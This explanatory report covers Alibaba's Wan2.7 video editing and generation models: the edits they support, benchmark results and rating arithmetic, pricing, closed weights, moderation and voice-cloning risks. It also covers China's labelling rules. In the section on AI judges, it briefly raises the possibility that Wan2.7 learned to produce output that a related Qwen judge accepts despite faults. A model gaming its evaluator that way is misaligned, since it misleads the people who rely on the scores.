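A new camera path can require views that the original camera never recorded. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserve, Reveal, Expand*, divide the new picture into three parts:

- The original clip shows some parts clearly, and these should keep their appearance.
- Other parts lie within the original scene, but something hid them from the camera.
- The rest lies outside the original view.

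Alibaba's example of a clockwise circle around a person involves all of these. At the start, the camera shows her face as in the original video. As it moves to the side, it reveals her ear and the part of the wall that her head had covered. Halfway round, it faces the area behind the original camera, which may contain a window, a street or a film crew. The model can't recover what was really there, so it has to generate a believable version.

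Hu and colleagues make this division explicit. Their software builds a three-dimensional model of the moving scene and traces each point in the new view back to the original frames. If an original frame shows the point clearly, the software uses the colour from that frame as a guide. So if a woman turns around early in the clip, the software can use those frames when the new view shows her back later. Alibaba hasn't disclosed whether Wan2.7 does anything similar.

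Some camera movements require the model to invent much less than others. A slow move toward a face mostly enlarges what the clip already shows, although the model may have to add fine detail. Pulling back exposes new areas on every side, which the model has to generate.

The wording of the instruction matters too. The English version of another example asks for a "tilt-up while simultaneously looking down", which is contradictory because a tilt up points the camera upward. In the Chinese original, the camera rises while pointing down, as a drone might. In the circling example, the person should follow the camera's movement. If that means she turns to face it, the model has to change how she moves but doesn't have to invent her back.

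### Copying movement into a new scene

Copying reverses the usual aim of editing. Instead of changing one thing and keeping the rest, the model keeps one thing from the clip, such as a dance, a camera movement or a visual effect, and replaces most of the rest. Alibaba's guide has four examples:

- A person in a picture imitates the actions of a person in the clip.
- Five people's actions become those of a group singing and playing instruments at a roadside stall.
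- The clip's fast camera movement follows a woman from a picture along a red carpet.
- A special effect from the clip appears on a woman from a picture, who is standing in a street.

The difficulty depends on how well the old movement suits the new scene. A tall dancer's movements may not fit a small child, whose arms are too short to reach the same points. The five musicians' hands have to touch their instruments at the right moments, even if the people in the original clip held nothing. When the camera moves fast, each object is visible for less time, but the model has to generate more of the new place.

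The reference-to-video model also accepts clips, but it uses them mainly to determine what a character looks and sounds like. Alibaba Cloud recommends the editing model for copying actions, camera work or effects from a particular video. The editing model accepts only one clip, so a user can't transfer a dance from one video to a person in another. The new dancer has to come from a still picture or the prompt.

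### One instruction or several jobs

A user who wants several changes to a video, such as sunny weather, a new sweater and no train, can request them all at once or one at a time. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches. The success rate was 30.6% when all the changes were in one instruction and 23.7% when the models made them one at a time. Later edits often overwrote earlier ones, and faults built up because each edit started from the previous result.

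In a separate analysis of three open models, accuracy fell as the number of changes in a single instruction increased. A single instruction still makes sense for closely linked changes, such as new weather and the matching light. A difficult change to only one shot may be easier to make by extracting that shot and editing it separately, which also protects the rest of the film.

### Where the announcement and the documentation differ

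The guide has at least one example of every kind of change Alibaba listed when it promised control over "any video dimension". Several other promises in the announcement go beyond what the editing documentation supports.

| Announcement | Editing documentation |
|---|---|
| The suite makes clips of 2 to 15 seconds | Clips last 2 to 10 seconds |
| Audio clips can transform the weather | The model accepts no audio files |
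| The model supports over 50 emotional expressions | One example, sadness, and no list |
| Users can choose from dozens of camera movements | Two examples of new movements and one of copying |
| Lighting stays perfectly consistent when the camera work changes | No measurements |

The clearest mismatch between the announcement and the API concerns weather. Alibaba Cloud's announcement gave "using audio clips to transform weather conditions" as an example of control through several kinds of input. But the API accepts only text, a video and reference images, and Alibaba Cloud also lists only text, images and video as inputs for *wan2.7-videoedit*. The guide's weather example uses a written instruction.

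The claim may refer to a feature of the Wan website or to another model in the suite. The text-to-video model accepts audio, so a recording of thunder might lead it to generate a storm, but this would create a new clip rather than edit an existing one.

The documented limit on reference images has also changed. The API reference of 3 April 2026 allows three, while the later guide, the current Chinese reference and Qianwen's page allow four. Alibaba doesn't explain why, but it probably raised the limit after the launch. The April page also mentions a first frame as an image input, although its list of accepted types doesn't include one. The current Chinese reference no longer mentions it.

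## Independent tests of editing and generation

Alibaba's documentation describes the edits a user can request, but not how often Wan2.7 gets them right. Two tests independent of Alibaba measure that, although its competitors took part in both. Wu and colleagues published one, CoVEBench, in June 2026. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, ran the other, a set of blind comparisons that included its own editing system. For newly generated clips, the main evidence comes from public websites where visitors vote for the better of two videos.

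### How CoVEBench works

CoVEBench contains 416 source clips and 626 instructions. The clips last 3 to 21 seconds and come from stock-footage sites and research collections. The instructions request about three changes at once and average 45 words, compared with seven or eight in most of the older tests in the paper's comparison. Wu and colleagues argue that their instructions are closer to real requests. An advertiser adapting a campaign for another country, for example, may need a new actor, packaging and background but the same camera work.

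CoVEBench defines 83 combinations of edits, such as a new outfit, a new place and a new camera movement. For each clip, a language model picked the most suitable of five combinations and wrote an instruction for it. People then removed bad or repetitive results. The rules for writing instructions prohibited zooms and changes to sound or on-screen text, so CoVEBench doesn't test new dialogue. It also doesn't test reference images.

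Language models also drafted the checklist questions for each instruction. People corrected these and kept about two thirds, which left 9,990 questions, or roughly 16 per instruction. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an AI model that can process both video and text, answers them as the judge. It receives the edited clip, and also the original if the question requires a comparison.

### From checklist to score

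In one example from the paper, an espresso machine pours coffee into a glass cup against a black background. The instruction is to turn the background into a white wall and to add a cup on each side, both full of espresso with a layer of crema. Everything else should stay the same. The checklist has ten questions about the edits:

| Edit | Did the change happen? | Does it look real? |
|---|---|---|
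| Two more cups | Are there three cups? Are they in a row? Are all of them double-walled? | Does any cup float or look badly blurred? |
| Espresso in the side cups | Do both hold dark espresso? Do both have crema? | Does their coffee stay still? Does the middle cup overflow once it is full? Does the stream fall naturally? |
| White wall | Is the background white? | (no question) |

Three more questions cover what should stay the same: the two streams of coffee, the camera's framing and the machine's metal surface. From the answers, the researchers calculate four main scores:

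- Instruction following is the share of correct results in the middle column.
- Realism is the share of correct results in the right-hand column.
- The strict score, which the paper calls union accuracy, counts edits instead of questions. An edit earns a point only if the result is correct for every question about it.
- Preservation is the average of the judge's ratings, from 1 to 10, for the things that should stay the same. The paper reports it on a scale up to 100.

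The strict score can be much lower than the two scores it combines. Suppose a model makes all three edits, but one of the new cups floats above the tray and another has no crema. The model passes five of the six instruction questions (83%) and three of the four realism questions (75%). The first edit fails because of the floating cup and the second because of the missing crema, so only the white wall edit counts, and the strict score is one out of three, or 33%.

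### What Wan2.7 scored

The table shows the two closed models in the test, the two best open models, and VACE, Alibaba's earlier editing system. HappyHorse 1.0 is another Alibaba video model.

| Model | Instruction following | Realism | Strict score | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.7 | 82.0% | 80.0% | 56.9% | 87.9 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 76.5% | 84.5% | 55.2% | 92.7 |
| OmniWeaving | 57.2% | 61.8% | 30.1% | 85.1 |
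| Kiwi | 53.9% | 56.1% | 29.0% | 79.5 |
| VACE | 22.9% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 81.7 |

Wan2.7 has the best strict score, at 56.9%, but 43% of its edits still had at least one fault. Part of the gap between this score and the two scores near 80% arises because each edit has several questions, which gives it more ways to fail. If every edit had one question of each kind, failure rates of 18% and 20% would affect at most 38% of edits, so the strict score would be at least 62%.

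If faults occurred independently, Wan2.7 would get all three edits right about 18% of the time when a user requests three at once for the same clip (0.569 × 0.569 × 0.569). The real rate is probably higher, because faults tend to cluster in difficult clips, but Wu and colleagues don't report it.

HappyHorse made fewer of the requested changes than Wan2.7, but its edits looked more realistic and left more of the original intact. Each of these differences is about five points. The strict scores differ by only 1.7 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. A rough calculation that treats about 1,900 edits as separate trials shows that chance could move either model's strict score by about two points in either direction, so the test doesn't settle which model is better overall. It does suggest that Wan2.7 suits users who care most about getting the requested change, while HappyHorse suits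 those who care most about preserving the rest of the clip.

Wan2.7's lead over the open models is far too large to be chance, but the conditions weren't equal. Five of the eight open models ran at 480p or lower, which may have made their results look less realistic, and VACE ran without its usual masks. The paper lists run settings only for the open models, so it is unclear what resolution Wan2.7 ran at or whether prompt rewriting was on. The researchers presumably also had to shorten some source clips to fit Wan2.7's ten-second limit.

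In one of the paper's examples, Wan2.7 fails to edit a video of a man sitting on a balcony with a laptop as instructed. The instruction is to remove the laptop, keep the camera still, and have the man stand up and lean against a pillar at the far left. In Wan2.7's version, the camera moves, the man doesn't clearly stand or lean, and ghostly traces surround him as he moves. HappyHorse moves him to the left but doesn't make him stand up, and its camera also moves.

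The researchers also examined 100 edits from each of five models, including Wan2.7. They found that closed models' edits often broke the laws of physics or added objects that looked pasted on. This fits the balcony example, in which a new action has to match a new position and camera path.

### Can an AI judge be trusted?

Alibaba developed both the judge and the two highest-scoring models. This could affect the scores even if the judge has no information about who made a clip. If Alibaba used similar Qwen models to select training videos for Wan2.7, Wan2.7 may have learned to produce what such a judge accepts, including faults the judge fails to detect. Alibaba has not disclosed how it selected those videos.

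To check the judge, Wu and colleagues had human evaluators answer the same objective questions about 100 edits by Wan and Kiwi. The judge's answers matched theirs more than 93% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because many questions have only two possible answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Repeated runs of the judge on two open models changed the scores by less than half a point.

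This is a good answer to the main worry, although it leaves some room for error. If disagreements fell at random, 93% agreement per question would mean that a person and the judge agreed on all four espresso-cup questions only about 75% of the time. Many of these errors would cancel out over hundreds of clips, but they could still matter for a gap as small as the one between Wan2.7 and HappyHorse. The researchers also had people compare 60 pairs of edited clips side by side to check other measures, but all of those clips came from open models.

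The same judge, Qwen3.5-122B, did much worse in a different test. *VEFX-Bench* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked several AI models to rate edits from 1 to 4 and compared their ratings with those of trained people. For instruction following, the rank correlation between Qwen's ratings and the human ratings was only 0.379, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.731. CoVEBench's checklist probably makes the judge more reliable than broad ratings would, because answering a question like "Are there three cups?" is simpler than weighing several faults against each other to rate a whole edit.

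Three of CoVEBench's ten authors work on Kling at Kuaishou. Kuaishou would gain little from a test that ranks Alibaba's models first, so this conflict of interest is not a strong reason to doubt Wan2.7's high score. A bigger limitation is that the only closed models tested are Wan2.7 and HappyHorse, so the results can't show how Wan2.7 compares with commercial editors from other companies, including Kling.

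### Blind votes in EditingArena

ByteDance's comparison does include other companies' editors. The Bernini Team (2026), in *Bernini*, introduced an editing system of that name on 3 September and built a voting site, EditingArena, to compare it with four others. Each comparison has several steps:

1. An annotator describes a scene, and a video generator makes a clip of it.
2. The annotator writes an editing instruction in Chinese.
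3. The software picks two of the five systems and has both edit the clip.
4. The annotator sees the results side by side, in random order and without names, and votes for one of them, for "both good" or for "both bad".
5. The site reveals the names.

Some instructions were simple, such as "Remove the monk and keep everything else unchanged." Others required knowledge of how things change. One asked for a cup of coffee as it would look after three hours, with a film on the surface, dried stains on the rim and no steam, while the daylight turned into warm lamplight.

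Annotators make up new clips and instructions each time, so developers can't train a system on the test questions. But all the source clips are AI-generated, and the results may not carry over to real footage, which may contain camera shake, crowds or poor light that generated clips lack.

The five systems took part in 227 comparisons. The ratings come with 95% intervals, which show how much chance could have affected them.

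| System | Rating | 95% interval | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 1080 | 1020–1150 | 56 | 32 | 0 |
| Bernini | 1044 | 986–1105 | 57 | 39 | 0 |
| Wan2.7 | 1034 | 970–1097 | 40 | 30 | 1 |
| Grok Imagine | 964 | 906–1019 | 40 | 48 | 1 |
| Kling 3 Omni (standard) | 878 | 810–933 | 32 | 76 | 2 |

### How 40 wins become a rating of 1034

The ratings use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength s. The chance that system i beats system j is

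P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A second formula turns the strength into a rating:

R = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀(s)

A system of average strength has s = 1 and a rating of 1000. Wan2.7's rating of 1034 corresponds to a strength of 10^(34/400), or about 1.216. Its chance of beating an average system is therefore 1.216 / (1.216 + 1), or 54.9%.

To find the strengths, the software adjusts them until every system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A tie counts as half a win, so Wan2.7 has 40.5. The calculation can be checked against the published results for each opponent:

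| Wan2.7's opponent | Comparisons | Actual wins | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 19 | 5 | 8.2 |
| Bernini | 16 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Grok Imagine | 10 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Kling 3 Omni (standard) | 26 | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| Total | 71 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

Against HappyHorse, whose strength is about 1.585, Wan2.7's predicted number of wins is 19 × 1.216 / (1.216 + 1.585), or 8.2. Wan2.7 won fewer times than predicted against HappyHorse and more against Grok Imagine, but its total wins match the predicted total.

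The rating also corrects for the strength of the opponents. Wan2.7 won 57% of its 71 comparisons, counting the tie as half a win, while its rating implies a 54.9% win rate against an average system. The raw figure is slightly higher because 26 of the comparisons were against Kling, the weakest system.

### Why the top three have no clear order

The Bernini Team calculated the intervals by drawing new sets of votes at random from the recorded ones and recalculating the ratings, 1,000 times. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the results. Wan2.7's runs from 970 to 1097, so with different votes it could plausibly have finished below average or above HappyHorse's actual rating.

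Two ratings can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap, so each difference needs its own uncertainty estimate. Wan2.7 is 46 points behind HappyHorse. If the two errors are roughly independent, the uncertainty in that difference is the square root of 64² + 65², or about 91 points either way. The true gap could be anything from 137 points in HappyHorse's favour to 45 in Wan2.7's. Bernini and Wan2.7 are only 10 points apart, with an uncertainty of nearly 90. The only model clearly separated from Wan2.7 is Kling, which is 156 points behind it.

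The direct comparisons are also inconclusive. Wan2.7 beat Bernini nine times to seven, although Bernini has the higher rating. HappyHorse beat Wan2.7 14 times to five, which is better evidence of a real difference, but two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

More votes would narrow the intervals, but slowly, because halving an interval takes four times as many votes. The team would need about 75 times as many votes to distinguish two systems that are 10 points apart.

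ByteDance also had an interest in the result, since it ran the site and ranked its own system. Hiding the systems' names reduces the risk of bias, but an experienced annotator might have recognised Bernini because its output was 480p, while the other systems produced 720p. Neutral voters, however, would probably have preferred the sharper 720p clips. ByteDance did rank an Alibaba model first, and Bernini generates its pictures with a network based on Alibaba's open Wan2.2.

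### A second test from the same paper

The Bernini Team also compared the systems on Bernini-Bench, a fixed set of 300 edits in 22 categories. For 220 of the edits, the system gets a clip and an instruction, and for the other 80 it also gets a reference image. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated the results from 1 to 5, so this test avoids the concern about an Alibaba judge.

| Score from 1 to 5 | Wan2.7 | Bernini | Kling O3 |
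|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only: overall | 3.30 | 3.49 | 3.05 |
| Instruction only: following the instruction | 3.57 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| Instruction only: preserving the original | 3.11 | 3.65 | 3.09 |
| With a reference image: overall | 3.58 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| With a reference image: preserving the original | 3.48 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| With a reference image: matching the image | 3.62 | 3.67 | 3.61 |

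When editing without a reference image, Wan2.7 and Bernini followed instructions about equally well, but Wan2.7 changed more of what should have stayed the same. In blind side-by-side comparisons on the same benchmark, human evaluators also found that Bernini preserved the original better. These results and HappyHorse's lead on CoVEBench suggest that Wan2.7's main weakness against its closest rivals is making unwanted changes.

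The Bernini Team writes that Bernini again preserved the original best in edits with a reference image, but Wan2.7 has the higher score in the paper's table, 3.48 to Bernini's 3.24. Unless the table contains an error, Wan2.7 preserved the original better.

In one published example, Wan2.7 changed the lighting of the whole video when instructed to change a girl's hairstyle to match a picture. In another, it gave a teacup a new material, but the tea and tea leaves inside disappeared. ByteDance chose these examples to show Bernini's strengths, so they illustrate possible faults in Wan2.7 but don't show how common those faults are.

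To match Bernini's output, the team also reduced the Wan2.7 and Kling clips to 480p and 16 frames per second before the AI judge rated them. This makes the comparison of editing ability fairer, but it removes any advantage Wan2.7 gets from sharper pictures and smoother motion, which a customer paying for 1080p would see.

### Public rankings of generated video

Wan2.7 is seventh of 31 models on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which ranks video generators by public vote. Visitors see two videos made from the same starting picture and choose the better one without knowing which models made them. The page is undated, but the newest models on it were released in August 2026.

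| Place | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seedance 2.0 (720p) | 1,191 | ±7 | 15,007 |
| 5 | HappyHorse 1.1 | 1,106 | ±7 | 10,962 |
| 7 | Wan2.7 | 1,085 | ±8 | 5,124 |
| 8 | SkyReels V4 | 1,084 | ±8 | 5,366 |
| 9 | HappyHorse 1.0 | 1,084 | ±7 | 8,350 |
| 10 | Veo 3.1 | 1,084 | ±7 | 8,428 |
| 30 | Wan2.6 | 892 | ±8 | 6,259 |

Wan2.7 is effectively tied for seventh with the next three models. It leads each by one point, and Artificial Analysis gives all four a possible range of seventh to tenth. The intervals are much narrower than in EditingArena because there are many more votes.

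If the site uses the usual Elo scale, Wan2.7 would beat Wan2.6 in about 75% of comparisons and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 in about 35%. The rating gain over Wan2.6 is the clearest sign of progress.

Arena, a similar site created by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, added Wan2.7's image-to-video model in June 2026. On 24 June it announced that the model ranked fifth with a score of 1,434, ahead of every version of Google's Veo 3.1, but it gave no confidence interval. On Artificial Analysis, Wan2.7 and Veo 3.1 have nearly the same score. The two sites have different voters, prompts and dates, so their results can differ.

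Scores can't be compared between sites. Artificial Analysis appears to set one older model, Seedance 1.5 Pro, at 1,000 and measure the others against it, while EditingArena sets the average at 1,000. Rankings also change quickly as new models arrive. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the top two image-to-video models on Arena scored 1,449 and 1,420 on 8 April. A score of 1,434 would have ranked second then, but by late June it ranked fifth.

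Wan2.7's text-to-video model is harder to rank because Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* lists Wan2.6 but not Wan2.7, in a version whose newest entry dates from May 2026. Wan2.6's position there is not a reliable guide to Wan2.7's, since the two are far apart in the image-to-video ranking.

Votes like these measure overall appeal, so a visitor may prefer a beautiful clip that ignores half the prompt. The rating also doesn't separate visual quality from sound quality. The image-to-video ranking covers only clips that start from an image, so it doesn't show how well Wan2.7 continues a clip, reaches a chosen last frame or keeps a character the same from one job to the next.

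### How researchers measure consistency

Software can measure some kinds of consistency by turning pictures into lists of numbers. CoVEBench does this for objects that an edit should leave alone. One program finds the object from its name, another traces its outline, and a third converts the area inside the outline into a list of numbers that represents its appearance. The software then compares the list for the original clip, a, with the list for the edited clip, b:

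similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the lists as vectors, so only their direction counts. Two identical lists give 1. On this measure, Wan2.7 scored 0.815 and HappyHorse 0.823. Lucy, an open model, scored highest at 0.834, but it also made far fewer of the requested changes.

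The same calculation can compare a face in one shot with the same face in the next, or with a reference photograph. But a low score across a cut doesn't always mean a mistake. A man in profile looks different from the same man from the front, so a correct change of angle can lower the score. A model that shows him from the front every time may score higher, even if the prompt specified a profile.

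Judges with a written scale can allow for such differences. In Bernini-Bench, a result earns 4 out of 5 for matching the reference image if it gets most of the important features right, including shape, colour, texture and identity. Wan2.7 scored 3.62, between "moderate" and "strong" resemblance. With only 80 test cases, the differences from Bernini (3.67) and Kling (3.61) are too small to mean much. The score is for editing existing clips, so it doesn't test the reference-to-video model.

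Consistency also depends on how shots fit together. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* describes a benchmark in which experts check the logic of the camera work, looking for shots that repeat the same information, uneven pacing, mismatched shot sizes and breaks of the 180-degree rule. Under that rule, the camera stays on one side of an imaginary line between two people. If it crosses the line at a cut, the person on the left appears on the right, and viewers may lose track of who is facing whom. A face-matching program would miss this mistake because both faces could still match across the cut.

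ByteDance's benchmark also measures how closely a clip matches its reference material, including people, movement, style and sound. The published image-to-video comparison includes Alibaba's Wan2.6 but not Wan2.7, and Gao and colleagues' editing test also used Wan2.6. Those scores don't show how well Wan2.7 would keep the detective's face the same from the wide shot to the close-up, or give the musician and the passer-by the right voices in a second clip.

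## Price, access and safeguards

Alibaba charges for Wan2.7-Video by the second, whether or not the clip follows the instruction. The cost of a usable clip therefore depends on both the per-second price and the number of attempts needed.

### From request to finished file

To use the API, a business needs a key, a secret code that identifies the customer, and an account with Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's platform for developers. Each key works only in its own region, so a program with a Beijing key can't send jobs to Singapore.

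In its editing reference, Alibaba Cloud documents a job that turns a five-second clip into claymation:

1. The business puts the clip at a public web address, because the request contains a link and not the video itself.
2. Its program sends the link with the instruction "Convert the entire scene to a claymation style" and settings such as the resolution.
3. The service returns a job number and the status "pending".
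4. The program checks the status every 15 seconds or so until it changes to "succeeded" or "failed".
5. The program downloads the finished MP4 file.

The sample job waited about 10 seconds in the queue and then ran for 3 minutes 44 seconds, within the usual range of one to five minutes. A program that checked every 15 seconds would find the result four minutes after submitting the job. Alibaba Cloud tells developers not to submit the same job again while they wait. It would presumably charge for the second submission too.

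The service deletes each video after 24 hours, and the job number expires too. A business that hasn't copied the video to its own storage by then loses it, and running the job again may not produce the same video.

Large customers also have to watch the traffic limits. The service accepts up to 300 new requests a minute for each model, and Alibaba Cloud allows 20 status checks a second by default. A customer that checks each job every 15 seconds can therefore track 300 jobs at once. Customers running more jobs can have the service notify their program when a job ends.

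People who don't write software can use the Wan website or the Qwen App, Alibaba's general AI app. Outside companies also resell access. Runware charges ten US cents per second at 720p. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, offers Alibaba Cloud's Wan2.7 for the same ten cents, but it lists only the three generation models, not the editing model.

### Prices per second

All four models cost the same per second. The table gives the list prices in yuan, mostly from Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*.

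| Region | 720p | 1080p |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Singapore, "Global" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Singapore, "International" | 0.73 | 1.10 |
| Tokyo (text-to-video model) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The two Singapore prices depend on where the computing happens. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation* (2026), "Global" jobs can run worldwide, while "International" jobs can run anywhere except mainland China. A customer who wants to keep footage off servers in mainland China therefore pays about 22% more at 720p and 10% more at 1080p. The International prices, 0.733924 and 1.100886 yuan, were probably converted from 10 and 15 US cents. The 10-cent price would match what the resellers charge at 720p.

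The Tokyo row comes from Alibaba Cloud's page for the text-to-video model. In August 2026, Alibaba Cloud listed editing in Tokyo at 0.086012 and 0.143353 yuan, about a seventh of the Beijing prices of 0.6 and 1 yuan. The Tokyo figures match the Beijing prices converted to dollars, so they are almost certainly dollar prices mislabeled as yuan, and a budget based on them would be about seven times too small.

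The price list has no Wan2.7 entry for Alibaba's regions in Virginia and Frankfurt, where customers can use Wan2.6. It also lists no free trial quota for Wan2.7 through the API. A developer who doesn't set the resolution gets 1080p, which costs two thirds more than 720p.

### Two bills

The text-to-video and image-to-video models charge only for the finished video. The detective story, at 15 seconds and 1080p, costs 15 yuan in Beijing. The editing model also charges for the clip that the user supplies:

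billed seconds = length of the original + length of the result

The claymation clip lasts 5.02 seconds both before and after the edit, so Alibaba bills for 10.04 seconds. At 720p in Beijing, the edit costs 10.04 × 0.6 = 6.02 yuan, or about 1.2 yuan per finished second. At 1080p it costs 10.04 yuan.

Because of this rule, cutting a clip before editing it saves money. A user who cuts out the detective's three-second close-up and repairs it pays for six seconds, or 6 yuan at 1080p. Generating the whole story again costs 15 yuan, so two repair attempts are cheaper than a new version, but three cost more, at 18 yuan.

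The reference-to-video model charges for the finished video and for at most five seconds of reference clips. Alibaba Cloud divides those five seconds equally among the clips:

billed seconds = length of the result + the sum of min(dᵢ, 5/n)

Here n is the number of reference clips, dᵢ is the length of clip i, and "min" means the smaller of the two values. If a user makes a ten-second video with two reference clips of four and two seconds, each clip can count for up to 2.5 seconds.

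| Item | Actual length | Billed length |
|---|---|---|
| Finished video | 10 s | 10 s |
| First reference clip | 4 s | 2.5 s |
| Second reference clip | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | | 14.5 s |

The bill is 14.5 × 0.6 = 8.70 yuan at 720p in Beijing, or 14.50 yuan at 1080p. The half second that the second clip leaves unused doesn't carry over to the first. Reference pictures are free, so the same scene with two photographs instead of the clips would cost 6 yuan at 720p.

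This rule can cost customers more than the one for Wan2.6, under which Alibaba divided the five seconds among pictures as well as clips, lowering the limit for each clip. The scene with the musician and the passer-by uses one clip and four pictures. With Wan2.6, Alibaba would bill at most one second for the clip, for a total of 11 seconds, but with Wan2.7 it can bill up to five, for a total of 15. The price per second is the same, so the scene can cost 36% more with Wan2.7. The customer may benefit if the model also uses more of the clip.

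### What a failed attempt costs

Alibaba doesn't charge for failed jobs, but it counts a job as failed only if the service returns an error instead of a video. A customer who asks the model to remove a train therefore still pays if it also changes a passenger's face.

Wan2.7's strict score was 56.9% in the test by Wu and colleagues. If every attempt had that chance of success, an edit would take roughly 1 / 0.569 = 1.76 attempts on average, raising the price of a five-second clip from 6.02 yuan to about 10.6 yuan. The real number of attempts is probably lower on average for a change of style and higher for a new camera path.

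### Are the weights open?

Alibaba does not appear to have published the weights of Wan2.7-Video. In June 2026, the official *Wan* page on GitHub featured two projects, neither of them a Wan2.7 model. One was a copy of a general software library for diffusion models, and the other, Wan-skills, helps AI agents use Wan's services.

The confusion is understandable, because Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 were open and widely used. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Releases Wan2.2 to Uplift Cinematic Video Production*, people had downloaded the Wan2.1 models, including VACE, more than 5.4 million times by the time Wan2.2 came out. The Wan2.2 weights are still on Hugging Face, for example on Wan-AI's *Wan2.2-T2V-A14B* page.

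Some websites assume the same of the new version. *About Wan 2.7*, on wan27video.pages.dev, claims that the weights are on Hugging Face and the code is on GitHub, but the site is unofficial and unreliable on other details too. OpenRouter's listing suggests that the weights are not open, because it has only one provider for Wan2.7. Any company with enough hardware could host a model with open weights, so a popular one would normally have several providers.

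Closed weights prevent researchers from running most of the experiments that have explained the older models. Open weights let Li and colleagues retrain Wan2.1 with its own errors to show why long videos drift, and let ByteDance build its Bernini editor partly on Wan2.2. With Wan2.7, outsiders can only submit jobs and study the results. They can't check the architecture, and they can't repeat an experiment once Alibaba withdraws the version they used.

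Users can't run Wan2.7 on their own machines, as they could with Wan2.2. A hospital that wants to edit footage of patients, for example, now has to upload it. In its *Service Agreements*, Alibaba Cloud promises not to train models on what customers send or receive through the API. But in the trial service it collects both inputs and outputs, and users may only evaluate the model with the results, not publish or sell them. An advertiser who likes a clip from the free trial would have to make it again through the paid service.

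The hosted service spares users the cost of hardware. According to *Wan*, the Wan2.2 release notes, the larger models in their basic set-up need a graphics card with at least 80 gigabytes of memory. The 5-billion-parameter version runs on a consumer card with 24 gigabytes, but it takes up to nine minutes to make a silent five-second clip at 720p. Closed weights also let Alibaba enforce its safeguards, whereas someone who runs Wan2.2 at home can leave out any check on its output.

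### Moderation and the visible mark

Alibaba Cloud reviews prompts and images before the model runs, and the finished video afterwards. If either check finds a problem, the customer gets an error message instead of the video. There is one message for content that failed inspection and another for suspected infringement of intellectual property, which a request for a famous cartoon character might trigger.

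Checking the output matters because harmless inputs can produce a harmful video. For example, a portrait and the prompt "she takes off her coat" might both pass the input checks but produce a video that fails the output check. The description of the input checks mentions prompts and images but not the clip a user wants to edit, although Alibaba may check that too. The company doesn't publish how often the checks miss harmful content or block acceptable work.

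The second safeguard is a visible "AI-generated" mark in the lower right corner of the clip. It is off by default, so a developer has to switch it on in each request, as many of Alibaba's own code samples do. The mark is also easy to crop out.

### Putting new words in a real person's mouth

The editing model can give a speaker new lines in the same voice, and the reference-to-video model can copy a voice from a short recording, a feature that Alibaba Cloud advertises as "audio timbre cloning". Moderation filters can't detect whether the person agreed to this, because an inoffensive sentence sounds the same either way.

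If a manager records a message to staff about a new office, someone could change one sentence so that she announces redundancies. The room, her clothes and her gestures are real, and staff may remember the original recording, so they would have little reason to doubt the new version. The model only has to change her words and the movement of her face, whereas a clip made entirely from text would also have to get the room, clothes and gestures right.

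The edit wrongs both the manager, who agreed to record only the original message, and her staff, who are misled. These problems can occur separately. A visible label would warn the staff but wouldn't give the manager back control over her voice. If she approved the new sentence and it was untrue, her staff would still be deceived even though she had consented.

The same feature has good uses, such as translating a line with the actor's approval or correcting a product name that a company's presenter got wrong. In such cases it makes sense for the speaker to approve the exact words and where the clip will appear, because permission to "edit the video" could cover almost anything.

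Alibaba Cloud's rules on voices are strictest in its free trial service, where users may clone only their own voices and may not use recordings of other people or of minors. Even an actor's written permission would not be enough. The same terms contain no such rule for the paid API, where a business might well want an actor's voice. The terms also make users of trials and ready-made tools solely responsible for legal claims over the content. This may discourage misuse, but it doesn't stop a false clip from spreading.

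### China's labelling rules

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies jointly issued them as the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the accompanying technical standard.

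The rules cover both visible and hidden labels. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* lists the opening screen and the edges of the playback area among the suitable places for a visible label on a video. The provider must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture and sound. This label identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The rules also encourage digital watermarks, which are signals in the picture or sound itself.

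A company in Shanghai that changes a presenter's line and posts the clip online would have duties of its own. As Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) explains, users who publish AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The platform then makes its own check. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* sets out three outcomes:

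| What the platform finds | Label it adds |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the file | AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares the content as AI-generated | possibly AI-generated |
| Neither, but other signs of AI | suspected AI-generated |

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) describes an exception to these rules that lets a provider supply content without a visible label if certain conditions concerning the user are met. This may be why Alibaba leaves the visible mark off by default and lets its customers choose whether to add it. The company in Shanghai would still have to label the clip when it posts it.

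### The EU's transparency duties

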